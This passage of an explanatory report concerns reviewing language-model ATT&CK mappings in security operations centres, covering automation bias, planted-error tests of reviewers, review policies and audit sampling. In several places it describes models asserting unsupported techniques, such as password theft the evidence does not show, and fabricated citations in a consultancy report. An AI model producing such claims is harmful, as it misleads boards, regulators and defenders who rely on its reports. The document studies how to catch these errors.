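The two percentages count slightly different things, since a technique that appears in 20 logs counts once in the first and 20 times in the second. More seriously, the researchers had to translate the sandbox reports into Windows event logs before they could run the rules. If the translation lost a detail, a rule could miss something it would catch on a real computer. The 15% is therefore not the detection rate a company should expect from Sigma. The 98% that a coverage map would show is not an estimate of that rate either.

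Part of the problem is that anyone can write anything in the tag field. *The Exclusion Ratchet* reports that no process compares Sigma's tags with what the rules match. One rule detects failed attempts to open the database of the Windows service manager, but it is tagged T1010 (Application Window Discovery), a different behaviour. Of the 3,110 rules in the library in spring 2026, 348 were tagged with a tactic but no technique, and another 1,058 were tagged only with parent techniques that have sub-techniques.

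Coverage can also be thin. The library covered 329 techniques, which must include sub-techniques because Enterprise has fewer parent techniques than that. Of these, 84, about a quarter, had only one rule. A two-colour map shows them the same way as techniques with 50 good rules, even though one wrong tag or broken query would leave any of them uncovered.

A cell on a coverage map also keeps its colour when exclusions weaken its rule. Over nine years, Sigma's maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. They lasted just as long when the rule was the library's only coverage for its technique. In 2021, a maintainer added taskhostw.exe, a Windows program, to the exclusions of a rule that monitors lsass.exe. The maintainer may have had a good reason, but no coverage map would show the change.

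Conifers examined 14,652 detections across its customers and concluded that 47% of those in the average organisation needed attention, although coverage dashboards showed all of them as deployed. Some had conditions that could never be true or relied on log sources that had stopped sending data. The 47% also includes duplicates and noisy rules, which do fire, so it is not the share of rules that can't detect anything. BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025) reports a narrower figure from CardinalOps' 2025 data, in which 13% of rules would never trigger. Conifers and CardinalOps both sell remedies for the faults they count.

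A rule may work well and still catch only one form of its technique. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) reports tests of Mimikatz that Picus, which sells attack simulations, ran in its customers' networks. Security products blocked the tool 94% of the time when it read credentials from LSASS memory, 17% when it used other memory locations and 3% when it read the local registry. These blocking rates don't measure whether a SOC would get an alert, but they show how much variety a single cell for T1003 can hide. The freight company's new rule covers only lsass.exe, but a map of parent techniques would show all of OS Credential Dumping as covered.

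Some research also measures coverage by matching labels. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues scored AUTOSIGMA, the rule-writing system, by comparing the techniques in each threat report with those in the generated rules, using a language-model tool to map them. A rule can earn credit on this measure even if it never fires. If a model assigns the same unsupported technique to both the report and the rule, the mistake counts as coverage.

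### Public cases of unsupported claims

Two public cases from 2025 show professional reports going out with claims that their sources didn't support.

The first is Deloitte's report on a computer system for enforcing welfare rules, for which Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that the report cited publications that didn't exist. Deloitte issued a corrected version and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The corrected version removed the false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

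The case shows that fabricated details can get past both a large firm's review and its client, and that an outside reader with specialist knowledge may be the first to catch them. It doesn't show how often this happens, and the report had nothing to do with security operations. Rudge could look up the citations because the report was public. Very few people outside a company can compare its board paper with its logs, so outsiders are less likely to catch fabricated details in SOC reporting.

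The second case, which is closer in subject, is a working paper that a research group at the MIT Sloan School of Management wrote with the security company Safe Security. The paper claimed that about 80% of the ransomware attacks it examined were AI-driven. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that it labelled well-known criminal groups as users of AI without evidence. MIT withdrew the paper from its website in November 2025.

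No public evidence shows that a language model invented the 80% figure. The case is useful because it shows how doubtful labels produced a precise statistic about attackers, which then carried a respected institution's name. A SOC that counts techniques from unreviewed mappings does the same thing on a smaller scale.

Neither case involves an ATT&CK identifier, and there is no well-known public case of a company reporting a fabricated technique to its board. The absence of such a case is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because board papers are confidential and a company that found such an error would have little reason to announce it.

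### Disclosure and management duties

Some reports have legal consequences. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rules require a listed company to disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. If some of this is still unknown, the company must amend the filing later.

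Inaccurate statements can be expensive. In October 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million to settle SEC charges that it had described its cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. Unisys had understated the problem, but overstating one, for example by reporting a fabricated credential theft, can also mislead investors.

The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 applies to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including parts of transport. Article 20 requires their management to approve and oversee cybersecurity measures, and exposes managers to liability for breaches. Article 23 requires organisations to submit an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, normally, a final report within a month of that notification. The final report must cover the incident's severity, impact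 and likely cause.

None of these texts mentions ATT&CK, and a wrong identifier in an appendix is unlikely to break any law by itself. But somebody could use it to decide whether an incident is material, or give it to a regulator as the cause. The 24-hour deadline makes this more likely, because a SOC may have a model's draft ready before anybody has checked the logs. A company can meet the deadline honestly by marking early findings as provisional.

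### Reviewing the board paper

A report's reviewer needs the review records for the mappings, the rule list behind the coverage map, and enough time to compare both with the text.

1. Trace every figure to reviewed mappings. "Six techniques observed" leads to four accepted records and one on hold, so the number changes. If a figure has no records behind it, it comes out.
2. Separate what the evidence shows from what somebody inferred and what nobody has reviewed. The hourly task is an observation. That the intruder wanted to stay on the computer is an inference, though a good one. The web traffic is still waiting for a check of the network logs.
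3. State the ATT&CK release and the denominator beside each percentage. The reader should also learn whether a coloured cell means that a rule exists or that the rule fired in a test.
4. Compare any model-written summary with its sources, sentence by sentence. Small changes of wording matter, such as "can steal passwords" becoming "stole passwords", or a held mapping losing its "possibly".
5. Name the person who signs. This should be someone who has seen the records and has the authority to hold the paper back. "Prepared by the SOC" gives a director nobody to question.
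6. Keep a list of who received the report, so that a correction can reach them.

The fourth check also applies when a model prepares a version for outsiders, such as an insurer or an industry group. Vasan and colleagues planted a fictional victim's names, addresses and machine names in published incident reports and asked models to remove them. GPT-5.5 found 91 of the 92 planted values when told to put privacy first, but it also removed 50 others that identified nobody. When told to keep the report useful, it missed ten of the planted values. The privacy-first version might lack the detail a reader needs to check a claim, and the other version would expose the victim. A person has to decide what each audience needs before the model removes anything.

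CISA's advisories are a good model for presenting the mappings. They put the identifier in the text next to the behaviour it describes, and repeat it in a table with the technique's name and a sentence on how the attacker used it. They also state which ATT&CK release they use. A board paper doesn't need the identifiers in its main text, but an appendix in this form would let a director's adviser trace any claim to its evidence in a minute or two.

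For the freight company, the review changes the paper considerably:

| Draft | After review |
|---|---|
| "Six techniques observed" | "The incident report supports four techniques. A fifth, the use of web traffic to control the computer, awaits a check of the network logs." |
| "Techniques per incident up from three to six" | Removed, because analysts counted the earlier incidents and a model counted this one |
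| "Intruders are after staff passwords" | "The incident report contains no evidence of password theft. A search of the computer's logs is under way." |
| "We detect 31% of attacks" | "We have rules for 70 of the 227 techniques in ATT&CK Enterprise version 20.1. We have not yet tested them all." |

If the draft has already gone to the board, the company needs to send a correction, not just a new version of the file, because directors may have acted on the old one. The correction should name the original paper, the false claim and any decision that relied on it. It might read, "The December paper named credential theft as a priority because of the finance incident. The incident report does not support this. The board may wish to reconsider the spending it approved on that basis."

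The SOC should also search for the withdrawn mapping in earlier trend charts, the coverage map and anything it sent to insurers, regulators or partners. Whoever signed the first paper should sign the correction. If a trend included the mapping, the SOC must recalculate every affected quarter, since correcting only the latest one would make the trend show a fall in credential theft that never happened.

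## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Nearly every safeguard described so far depends on a person noticing when the model is wrong, such as the second analyst who reads the incident report, the engineer who approves a rule or the manager who signs the board paper. Nobody seems to have measured whether reviewers catch these errors in ATT&CK mappings, but there is evidence from medicine, email triage and SOCs that already work with language models.

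### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it adequately. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit code, summarises the research on people and distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, people follow bad advice, as when an analyst accepts T1003.001 from the freight company's list. In an error of omission, they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when an analyst overlooks the fake svchost.exe because the list doesn't include masquerading.

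The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies the human preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. Accepting a model's suggestions without checking them seems sensible when they are usually correct. If 19 out of 20 mappings are right, a reviewer who reads every passage spends most of the day confirming correct mappings, and checking has come to feel pointless by the time the false one appears.

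Fluent explanations can make this worse. Suppose the model had justified T1003.001 by writing that "the intruder established persistence on a finance workstation, where credentials are a typical next objective". The sentence is plausible but contains no evidence of credential theft. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can easily check a quotation with a sentence number, but still has to search the report to check a paragraph of general reasoning.

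The effect of time pressure is not entirely clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 AI-supported assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right judgement with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure left that share roughly unchanged but made the resulting errors larger. The risk when the AI is wrong is higher than 7%, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right.

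*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their own work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much weaker effects. Results from online workers therefore probably exaggerate the problem for SOC analysts, who know the material and are accountable for the outcome.

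### The source of "three times as many attacks"

In October 2026 the Russian security site SecurityLab published an article by Antipov (2026), *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* ("The AI investigator in the monitoring centre"). According to its subheading, analysts who were told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as those who worked without a hint. The figure probably comes from a Microsoft trial of its own product, which Bono (2025) describes in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. In that trial, the ratio was 2.7 for the same comparison.

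In the trial, 167 external security analysts each classified 25 real emails, reported by Microsoft employees, as malicious or not malicious. The 52 analysts in the control group saw the emails in random order with no mention of AI. Another 56 saw the AI's verdict and a short justification, with the emails it had classified as malicious first. A third group of 59 saw the emails in that same order without being told why.

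The AI had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted some. Each queue contained one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict, both with believable justifications. The analysts who saw verdicts also learned that "malicious" verdicts were about 80% reliable and "not malicious" verdicts about 95%.

| Email and AI verdict | Wrong, with AI verdict | Wrong, control group | p-value |
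|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, AI right | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, AI right | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, AI said "malicious" | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Malicious, AI said "not malicious" | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

SecurityLab's claim resembles the last row. Each person had only one such email, so the percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52, and the true ratio could be well above or below 2.7. The order of the queue may explain part of the gap. Analysts with the AI met the mislabelled attack somewhere after the first five emails, perhaps when they were tired or assumed they had already seen the dangerous ones. The third group had the same order, so its results could show how much of the gap the order explains, but the published comparison of errors leaves that group out.

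The analysts who deferred to the AI weren't necessarily careless. They earned one point for each harmless email they sorted correctly and four for each malicious one. Accepting all 20 "not malicious" verdicts would earn 19 points, while an unaided analyst with the control group's error rates would average about 16 on the same emails. Deferring to the AI was therefore the better way to earn points, even though it guaranteed that the attack got through.

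A false "malicious" verdict is the closer parallel to a fabricated technique in mapping review, because both assert something that didn't happen. Analysts with the AI were not significantly more likely than the others to make this mistake, but about half of each group made it. A false "not malicious" verdict is more like an omission from the model's list, and the AI made this mistake more common. The parallel is loose, though. The analysts spent less than a minute on an average email and had two possible answers, while a mapping reviewer has to read a report and choose from hundreds of techniques.

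Bono also reports that if analysts review only the emails that the AI flags, they find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, or about three times as many under more pessimistic assumptions. He concludes that a SOC gains little by having people recheck the "not malicious" verdicts, since reviewers mostly agree with them. Skipping that recheck may suit a high-volume email queue, but it is less attractive for a threat report, where an omitted technique can leave a gap in detection for years.

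### Analysts at work with language models

Other studies show how analysts use a model's output but mostly don't measure how often they catch its mistakes. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a university SOC where six experienced analysts used an AI assistant on 108 tickets. The assistant queried the SOC's tools and drafted a report, which the researchers compared with the one the analyst filed. Analysts reused some or all of the text in 91% of tickets but kept the assistant's verdict in only 67%, so many were judging the tickets for themselves.

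The analysts' corrections mostly made the verdict less serious. They closed 26 of the assistant's 40 "uncertain" alerts as benign, along with seven it had called malicious, and made the verdict more serious on only two tickets. Many of these changes were probably right. Fifteen of the 26 involved a tunnelling service that the analysts knew students commonly run on their own devices, information the assistant lacked. But nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study can't show how many real attacks the analysts dismissed. They also deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty from 26 tickets, so later readers of those reports wouldn't know about it.

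One of the 108 tickets contained a clear fabrication. The alert linked to a page about a malware sample as background, and the assistant reported the sample as if it were on the computer. The analyst still closed the ticket as benign, which is encouraging because the mistake closely resembles a fabricated mapping. The researchers found no other fabrications, although they would have missed any that fooled both them and the analyst.

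In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, a Google study, 18 analysts compared human-written and model-written summaries of 50 real incidents. They preferred the human-written summary 128 times and the model's 83 times, largely because the models left out important details. Analysts can spot such omissions by comparing two summaries, but a reviewer who sees only the model's has to check it against the evidence.

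Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025) found that analysts were 22–29% more accurate and 45–61% faster in simulated investigations with help from an AI product made by the vendor Dropzone. Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn’t* reports 148 participants and describes the study as Dropzone's. The accuracy gain is compatible with Bono's result, because a tool that is usually right can raise average accuracy even if its users still follow it when it is wrong.

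Analysts' confidence that they can catch AI errors is weak evidence that they do. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* reports a poll of 500 security professionals and leaders by the vendor Swimlane, in which 92% were confident that they could spot an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports a survey of 536 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Two thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had done so more than 20 times. These figures are probably too low, because people can report only the mistakes they eventually noticed. The article also quotes a SANS instructor who thinks classroom teaching can show analysts how AI fails but not how much to doubt a given output.

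Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. The practitioners said their concern was shifting from false alarms towards missed attacks as they delegate more to language models. The interviewers collected these perceptions but did not test anyone's performance.

None of these studies measures how well people review ATT&CK mappings. The closest is *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026), in which GPT-5.1 proposed techniques from malicious source code, and two annotators independently checked each proposal and searched for techniques the model had missed. The study treated the annotators' decisions as the correct answers, so it can't show how often they were wrong. More generally, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) calls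 studies of how an AI's confidence signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate alerts "scant".

### When experts disagree

Measuring a reviewer requires a list of correct answers, and experts don't always agree on one. Della Penna, Natella and colleagues (2025), in *CTI-HAL*, built a dataset from 81 threat reports by marking individual sentences and assigning a technique to each. To test its quality, two annotators independently worked through the same reports on the Russian group APT29. The researchers then calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

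α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In one report, the first annotator marked 22 passages and the second marked 19. One method of matching the text found 11 passages that both had marked, and the annotators chose the same technique for eight of them. They therefore disagreed on 3 of 11, or 0.27. Chance would produce disagreement of about 0.83, so alpha is 1 − (0.27 ÷ 0.83), or about 0.67. The average alpha across the APT29 reports was 0.70.

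Della Penna and colleagues call this "substantial" agreement, but Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

The calculation also leaves out every passage that only one person marked. Between them, the two annotators marked 30 different passages in the example report. They agreed on both the passage and the technique for eight (27%). The other two matching methods give 31% and 19%. These percentages overstate the disagreement, because the annotators may have marked different sentences about the same behaviour, and their final lists of techniques could be more alike. Even so, the annotators seem to have disagreed more about which passages to mark than about which techniques to assign.

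Disagreement between annotators limits what any test of reviewers can show. If the first annotator's labels for the 11 shared passages were the answer key and the second annotator were the reviewer, the reviewer would appear to be wrong 27% of the time. Omissions are even harder to score, because what one annotator counts as an omission may be a sentence the other didn't consider worth mapping.

Newer datasets don't necessarily solve the problem. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) covers 269 techniques and sub-techniques, but it describes having several experts relabel everything as impractical and uses language models as additional annotators. Models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately.

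Reviewers can reasonably disagree about some mappings, but others are wrong. A mapping is a *defensible alternative* if a passage shows the behaviour and the entry's official description fits it, even if another entry fits too. For example, Splunk's rule for repeated account lockouts fits both Valid Accounts and Brute Force. In the freight company's list, T1003.001 isn't defensible because no passage shows the behaviour, and T1485 isn't defensible because the official description doesn't fit.

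When two reviewers disagree, each should point to the passage and to the words in MITRE's description that match it. If both can, the team picks one mapping, notes the alternative and follows the same convention next time. If one reviewer can't point to a passage, the team uses the other's mapping.

### Ways to organise the review

A SOC can arrange the work so that reviewers rely less on the model's answer. The evidence for these arrangements varies widely, and none of it comes from an experiment on ATT&CK mappings.

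| Arrangement | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| The reviewer sees the evidence before the model's label | Experiments in other fields |
| The reviewer maps the whole report before comparing | Standard in research, untested as a check on models |
| The model must quote its evidence | Indirect |
| Two people review separately | Standard in research, untested as a check on models |
| Reviewers rotate | Reasoned advice only |

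Showing the evidence first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, making people think before they see the machine's answer. The reviewer reads a passage, writes down a technique or "none", and only then sees the model's label. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since experts in the tumour-cell experiment also recorded their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct judgements. The software should therefore keep the reviewer's first answer, and the reviewer should give a reason for any change.

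If the software shows only the passages the model cited, the reviewer will never see the sentence about svchost.exe. Mapping the whole report independently is the best protection against omissions, but it takes as long as doing the job without a model. A SOC might reserve it for important incidents or use it on a sample.

Requiring a quotation makes a missing source obvious. Banstola and colleagues saw that analysts value evidence they can check quickly. When an AI assistant began attaching screenshots from the SOC's tools, the median share of its draft that analysts kept in the final report rose from 50% to 97%. However, only three tickets predate the change, and the figure measures acceptance, not accuracy. A genuine quotation might even lead a hurried reviewer to accept a technique that the quotation doesn't support.

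Two reviewers help most if they make different mistakes. Suppose each catches 80% of false mappings. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2), so together they will catch 96%. But some false mappings convince everybody. If the second reviewer catches only half of what the first missed, the total is 90%. A second reviewer who can see the first one's "accept" will probably catch even fewer.

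Independent review also exposes doubtful cases that one person would have settled alone. Haque and colleagues had two researchers separately judge which security controls apply to which ATT&CK techniques. They disagreed 26 times, and a third researcher decided those cases. A SOC can use the same procedure when matching techniques to a report, although that is a different task.

Rotation means changing who reviews a given model's output or a given kind of report. It might stop reviewers from getting too used to a model that is usually right, and a newcomer may question a habit that the team no longer notices. It could also backfire, because the analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study used local knowledge that a newcomer wouldn't have.

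### A test with planted errors

A SOC can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting false mappings among real ones. The planted errors should be ones that software can't catch, which rules out nonexistent identifiers. Better choices are a technique that often accompanies the reported ones but isn't in the report, something the malware can do presented as something it did, or a neighbouring technique that the evidence rules out. Two analysts who won't take the test should agree on every answer beforehand and leave out any mapping with a defensible alternative, so that reasonable disagreements aren't counted as mistakes.

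Suppose the SOC plants 50 false mappings and the reviewers reject 40. The catch rate is 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. With only 50 cases, luck could easily have moved the result by several points, so the SOC should also calculate a range. The Wilson interval is a standard way to do this for percentages:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.80, n = 50, and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is about 67% to 89%. A manager who reports only "80%" hides the possibility that reviewers miss a third of false mappings.

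The interval assumes that each mapping is a separate trial. If five reviewers check the same 50 errors, the SOC doesn't have 250 independent results, because the reviewers are likely to miss the same errors. Catch rates for small groups of errors are also imprecise. If ten of the 50 errors involve neighbouring techniques and reviewers catch eight, the rate is again 80%, but the interval runs from 49% to 94%.

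The test also needs correct mappings. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 false ones and score 100%, while deleting every useful result. Suppose the SOC mixes in 150 correct mappings:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mappings | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| False mappings | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 145 | 55 | 200 |

The reviewers wrongly rejected 15 of the 150 correct mappings, a false rejection rate of 10% (interval about 6% to 16%). The share of correct mappings rose from 75% in the list before review to 93% (135 of 145) among those the reviewers accepted.

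In the malware-log test by Vasan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed 227 correct techniques and 161 wrong ones. As a rough estimate, reviewers with the two rates in this example would keep about 204 of the correct techniques and 32 of the wrong ones. Precision would rise from 0.59 to 0.86, but recall would fall from 0.89 to 0.80 because the reviewers would also reject about 23 correct techniques.

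To test whether reviewers catch omissions, the SOC removes some correct mappings from the model's list and counts how many the reviewers put back. This needs a separate score, which Bono's trial suggests may be the lower of the two. A reviewer who only accepts or rejects listed mappings will score zero.

Test conditions should be as close as possible to ordinary work, with the usual deadlines and proportion of errors. Reviewers should know that the SOC runs such tests but not which mappings are planted, because people who expect a trick will look harder than usual. The software must keep the planted mappings out of detection rules, coverage maps and shared intelligence, even if reviewers accept them.

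The same method can compare two arrangements, such as showing reviewers the evidence first or the label first, but it takes many cases. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 errors under one arrangement and 45 of 50 under the other, the intervals are 67–89% and 79–96%, and the difference could be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement from 80% to 90%, the SOC would need about 200 planted errors under each arrangement. A small team could take a year or more to collect that many, but several SOCs could do it sooner by sharing a set of test reports.

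## Deciding how much to review and what to leave to automation

Confirming mappings takes time that analysts could spend reading new reports, so a SOC needs a policy on which mappings a person must see. It can review every mapping, review only those that would do real harm if wrong, or let the system act on its mappings and have analysts check a random sample afterwards.

Most public arguments about automation in SOCs concern alerts, and most of the people making them sell security products or services. Arguments about speed apply only partly to mappings, because an alert may need an answer within minutes, while a mapping for the quarterly coverage map can usually wait a day.

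### The case for each policy

The error rate is the best reason to review everything. About a third of the techniques that GPT-5.5 proposed in the malware-log experiment were unsupported, and nobody knows which mappings people will reuse. A label that an analyst adds to an archived report in March may become the basis of a detection rule in June. Checking it in March also takes less work, because the evidence is at hand and there are no copies to trace. Vasan and colleagues conclude that an analyst needs to review every step of the process they tested, including mapping.

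In Rowe's *AI in the SOC*, Dan Petrillo, a vice-president at the security company BlueVoyant, argues against full autonomy. He points out that an automated system can't resolve some failures alone, such as a firewall update that breaks the software reading its logs. He also wants people to remain accountable when an incident becomes a business matter and somebody has to write a report that will stand up to scrutiny. BlueVoyant has a commercial interest in this debate. Petrillo reserves human validation for complex or unfamiliar cases and doesn't ask for a person to check every output.

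That position is close to the second policy, review according to consequence. A wrong label in an archive wastes a few minutes of a reader's time, but on a live rule it can hide a gap in detection for years. Aaron Bugal, a field chief information security officer at Sophos, makes a similar distinction in an interview with PCQuest. He wants a person to be able to review, interrupt or redirect any automated response that could disrupt users or essential systems. Automation can make other decisions under supervision, and it can take some precautions before the investigation ends if they are easy to reverse, such as stopping a suspicious process from spreading to other machines. Sophos sells managed detection to more than 60,000 customers and closes over half of its cases automatically, so it benefits if customers accept this arrangement.

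The second policy is difficult because somebody has to judge the consequence correctly. The consequence changes when a mapping moves, as it did with the March label, which was harmless until June.

The third policy, act and audit, looks best when the alternative is that nobody reads the material at all. According to an analysis of 25 million alerts cited in an article in The Hacker News, a company with 450,000 alerts a year can expect 54 real threats among the low-severity ones that analysts tend to skip. Reviewing all 450,000 at one minute each would take 7,500 hours, the work of more than four full-time analysts. The article promotes purpose-built "AI SOC" software, which it describes as 98% accurate. Even if that's true, the software would misjudge 9,000 of the 450,000 alerts each year, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the 54 threats would be among them.

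Delay is also risky. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, warned that automated attacks may unfold faster than people can respond. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* argues that waiting leaves alerts uninvestigated while attackers speed up. Its author works for Exaforce, which sells an AI platform for SOCs. The article says the platform cut one customer's average investigation time by 95%, but it gives no error rate. Its account of how teams hand over control is more useful. Teams start by having an analyst approve the actions the AI recommends. They log every step and let the AI act alone only on the categories of alert where it has built up a good track record.

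For mappings, a SOC can often avoid the delay by searching its logs for the technique immediately and holding back only the permanent rule until the review is done.

### What practitioners told researchers

Vasan and colleagues' survey of 18 practitioners shows that they can both want automation and distrust it. When asked where AI could help produce threat intelligence from logs, 13 chose mapping events to techniques. When asked about their concerns over AI in *sharing* intelligence, 14 lacked confidence that it would carry out a task correctly, and 13 expected it to introduce inaccuracies.

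These answers are compatible because the questions covered different stages of the work, and a person can think a task suitable for AI while expecting mistakes. At least nine of the 18 (13 + 14 − 18 = 9) must have both chosen the mapping option and reported a lack of confidence. In another question, 15 named unreliable outputs as one of the biggest hurdles to adopting AI.

The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about practitioners in general. The 18 respondents came from only five organisations, and even if they had been a random sample, 13 of 18 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 49% to 87%. The questionnaire also had no question about how much review a mapping needs. The answers are consistent with having machines propose mappings and people check them, but they give no reason to prefer reviewing all mappings over reviewing some.

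### A month's workload

Suppose a SOC processes 200 reports a month and its model performs as GPT-5.5 did on the 45 malware logs. GPT-5.5 proposed 303 techniques for those logs, of which 201 were right and 102 were wrong.

- Mappings: 303 ÷ 45 × 200 = about 1,347
- Unsupported mappings: 102 ÷ 45 × 200 = about 453

Some of the 453 are real behaviours labelled with the wrong technique. The experiment used a vote over three runs, so a SOC that runs its model only once may get a different number.

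The remaining inputs are assumptions: a reviewer takes three minutes per mapping and catches 80% of the unsupported ones, and a quarter of all mappings feed detection rules or executive reports. Under these assumptions, reviewing every mapping takes about 67 hours, a little under half of one analyst's month, and leaves about 91 unsupported mappings. Reviewing only the quarter that feeds rules or reports takes about 17 hours.

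If the unsupported mappings are evenly spread, the quarter of records that feeds rules and reports contains about 113 of them, and review reduces that to 23 under either policy. Full review takes an extra 50 hours and removes about 272 unsupported mappings from the rest of the SOC's records, or one every 11 minutes. That may be worthwhile if people often reuse those records, but not if nobody opens them.

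Each row below the first changes one assumption:

| Assumptions | Hours to review all | Unsupported left anywhere, if all reviewed | Hours to review the selected share | Unsupported left in rules and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes, 80% caught, a quarter selected | 67 | 91 | 17 | 23 |
| 1 minute each | 22 | 91 | 6 | 23 |
| 10 minutes each | 224 | 91 | 56 | 23 |
| 50% caught | 67 | 227 | 17 | 57 |
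| 95% caught | 67 | 23 | 17 | 6 |
| Half selected | 67 | 91 | 34 | 45 |

The second row is too optimistic, because a reviewer who spends one minute on a mapping will probably catch fewer errors than one who spends three. The SOC should measure review time and catch rate together, for example in a test with planted errors.

The choice of model also affects review time and the number of errors left. Based on counts from the same experiment, full review takes 86 hours and leaves 143 unsupported mappings with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 58 hours and 66 mappings with GLM 5.2. However, GLM would miss about 302 labelled techniques a month and Opus about 120. Finding these omissions means reading the reports in full, which takes another 50 hours at 15 minutes per report.

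If the SOC has only 17 hours a month for this work but requires a review of every mapping, it gets through about 50 reports and leaves 150 unread. At GPT-5.5's rate, those 150 would have yielded about 670 correct mappings and 340 unsupported ones. Losing the correct mappings is a fair argument against reviewing everything, but not against reviewing by consequence, which fits into the same 17 hours.

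Selective review leaves 340 unsupported mappings in the records, where the next user may take them for facts. The records therefore need a visible status such as "proposed". To prevent selective review from gradually turning into no review at all, the software should also keep proposed mappings out of rules, coverage maps and reports until somebody has reviewed them.

### Auditing a random sample

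A SOC that lets the system act still needs to know how often the system is wrong. Suppose an auditor checks 60 randomly chosen mappings and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing 60 correct mappings is (1 − p)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. With one error in the sample, the limit rises to nearly 8%.

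A 5% error limit allows up to 67 wrong mappings a month out of 1,347. Lowering the limit to 1% would require reviewers to check about 300 mappings and find no errors, which takes 15 hours at three minutes each.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every error in the sample. If the auditor catches only 80% of them, a clean sample of 60 puts the limit at about 6%.

At the error rates in the malware-log experiment, a sample of 60 mappings from GPT-5.5 would contain about 20 unsupported ones, enough for the audit to rule out automation. The models might make fewer errors on a SOC's own reports, and newer models may make fewer errors overall, but a team that wants to stop reviewing has to show this with its own sample.

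A good system can also fail by chance. If 2% of its mappings are wrong, it has only about a 30% chance of producing 60 correct ones in a row. To reduce this risk, the SOC can use a larger sample and allow a few errors. One error in 93 mappings, or two in 124, gives the same 5% limit. The SOC has to choose the sample size before it starts, because an auditor who keeps adding mappings until the result looks good is more likely to approve a system whose error rate is above the limit.

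The sample must also represent the mappings the team wants to automate. If only six of the 60 mappings came from raw logs and all six were correct, that result would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 39% on logs. A SOC that handles both logs and published reports should sample each separately. It should also spread the sample over many reports, because one misunderstanding can produce several wrong mappings in the same report.

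An audit result describes one particular combination of model, prompt, ATT&CK release and source. When any of these changes, the SOC has to draw a new sample:

- *Model*: error rates differed widely between models on identical malware logs. A vendor can also update a model it hosts, so the contract should require notice.
- *Prompt*: splitting the task into steps greatly improved GPT-4o's mappings, and a badly judged edit could have the opposite effect.
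- *ATT&CK release*: because of version 19, some answers that were right in March 2026 were wrong in May.
- *Source type*: the same model with the same kind of prompt can score far better on one dataset than on another.

If nothing changes, the SOC can check 20 mappings a month and combine three months.

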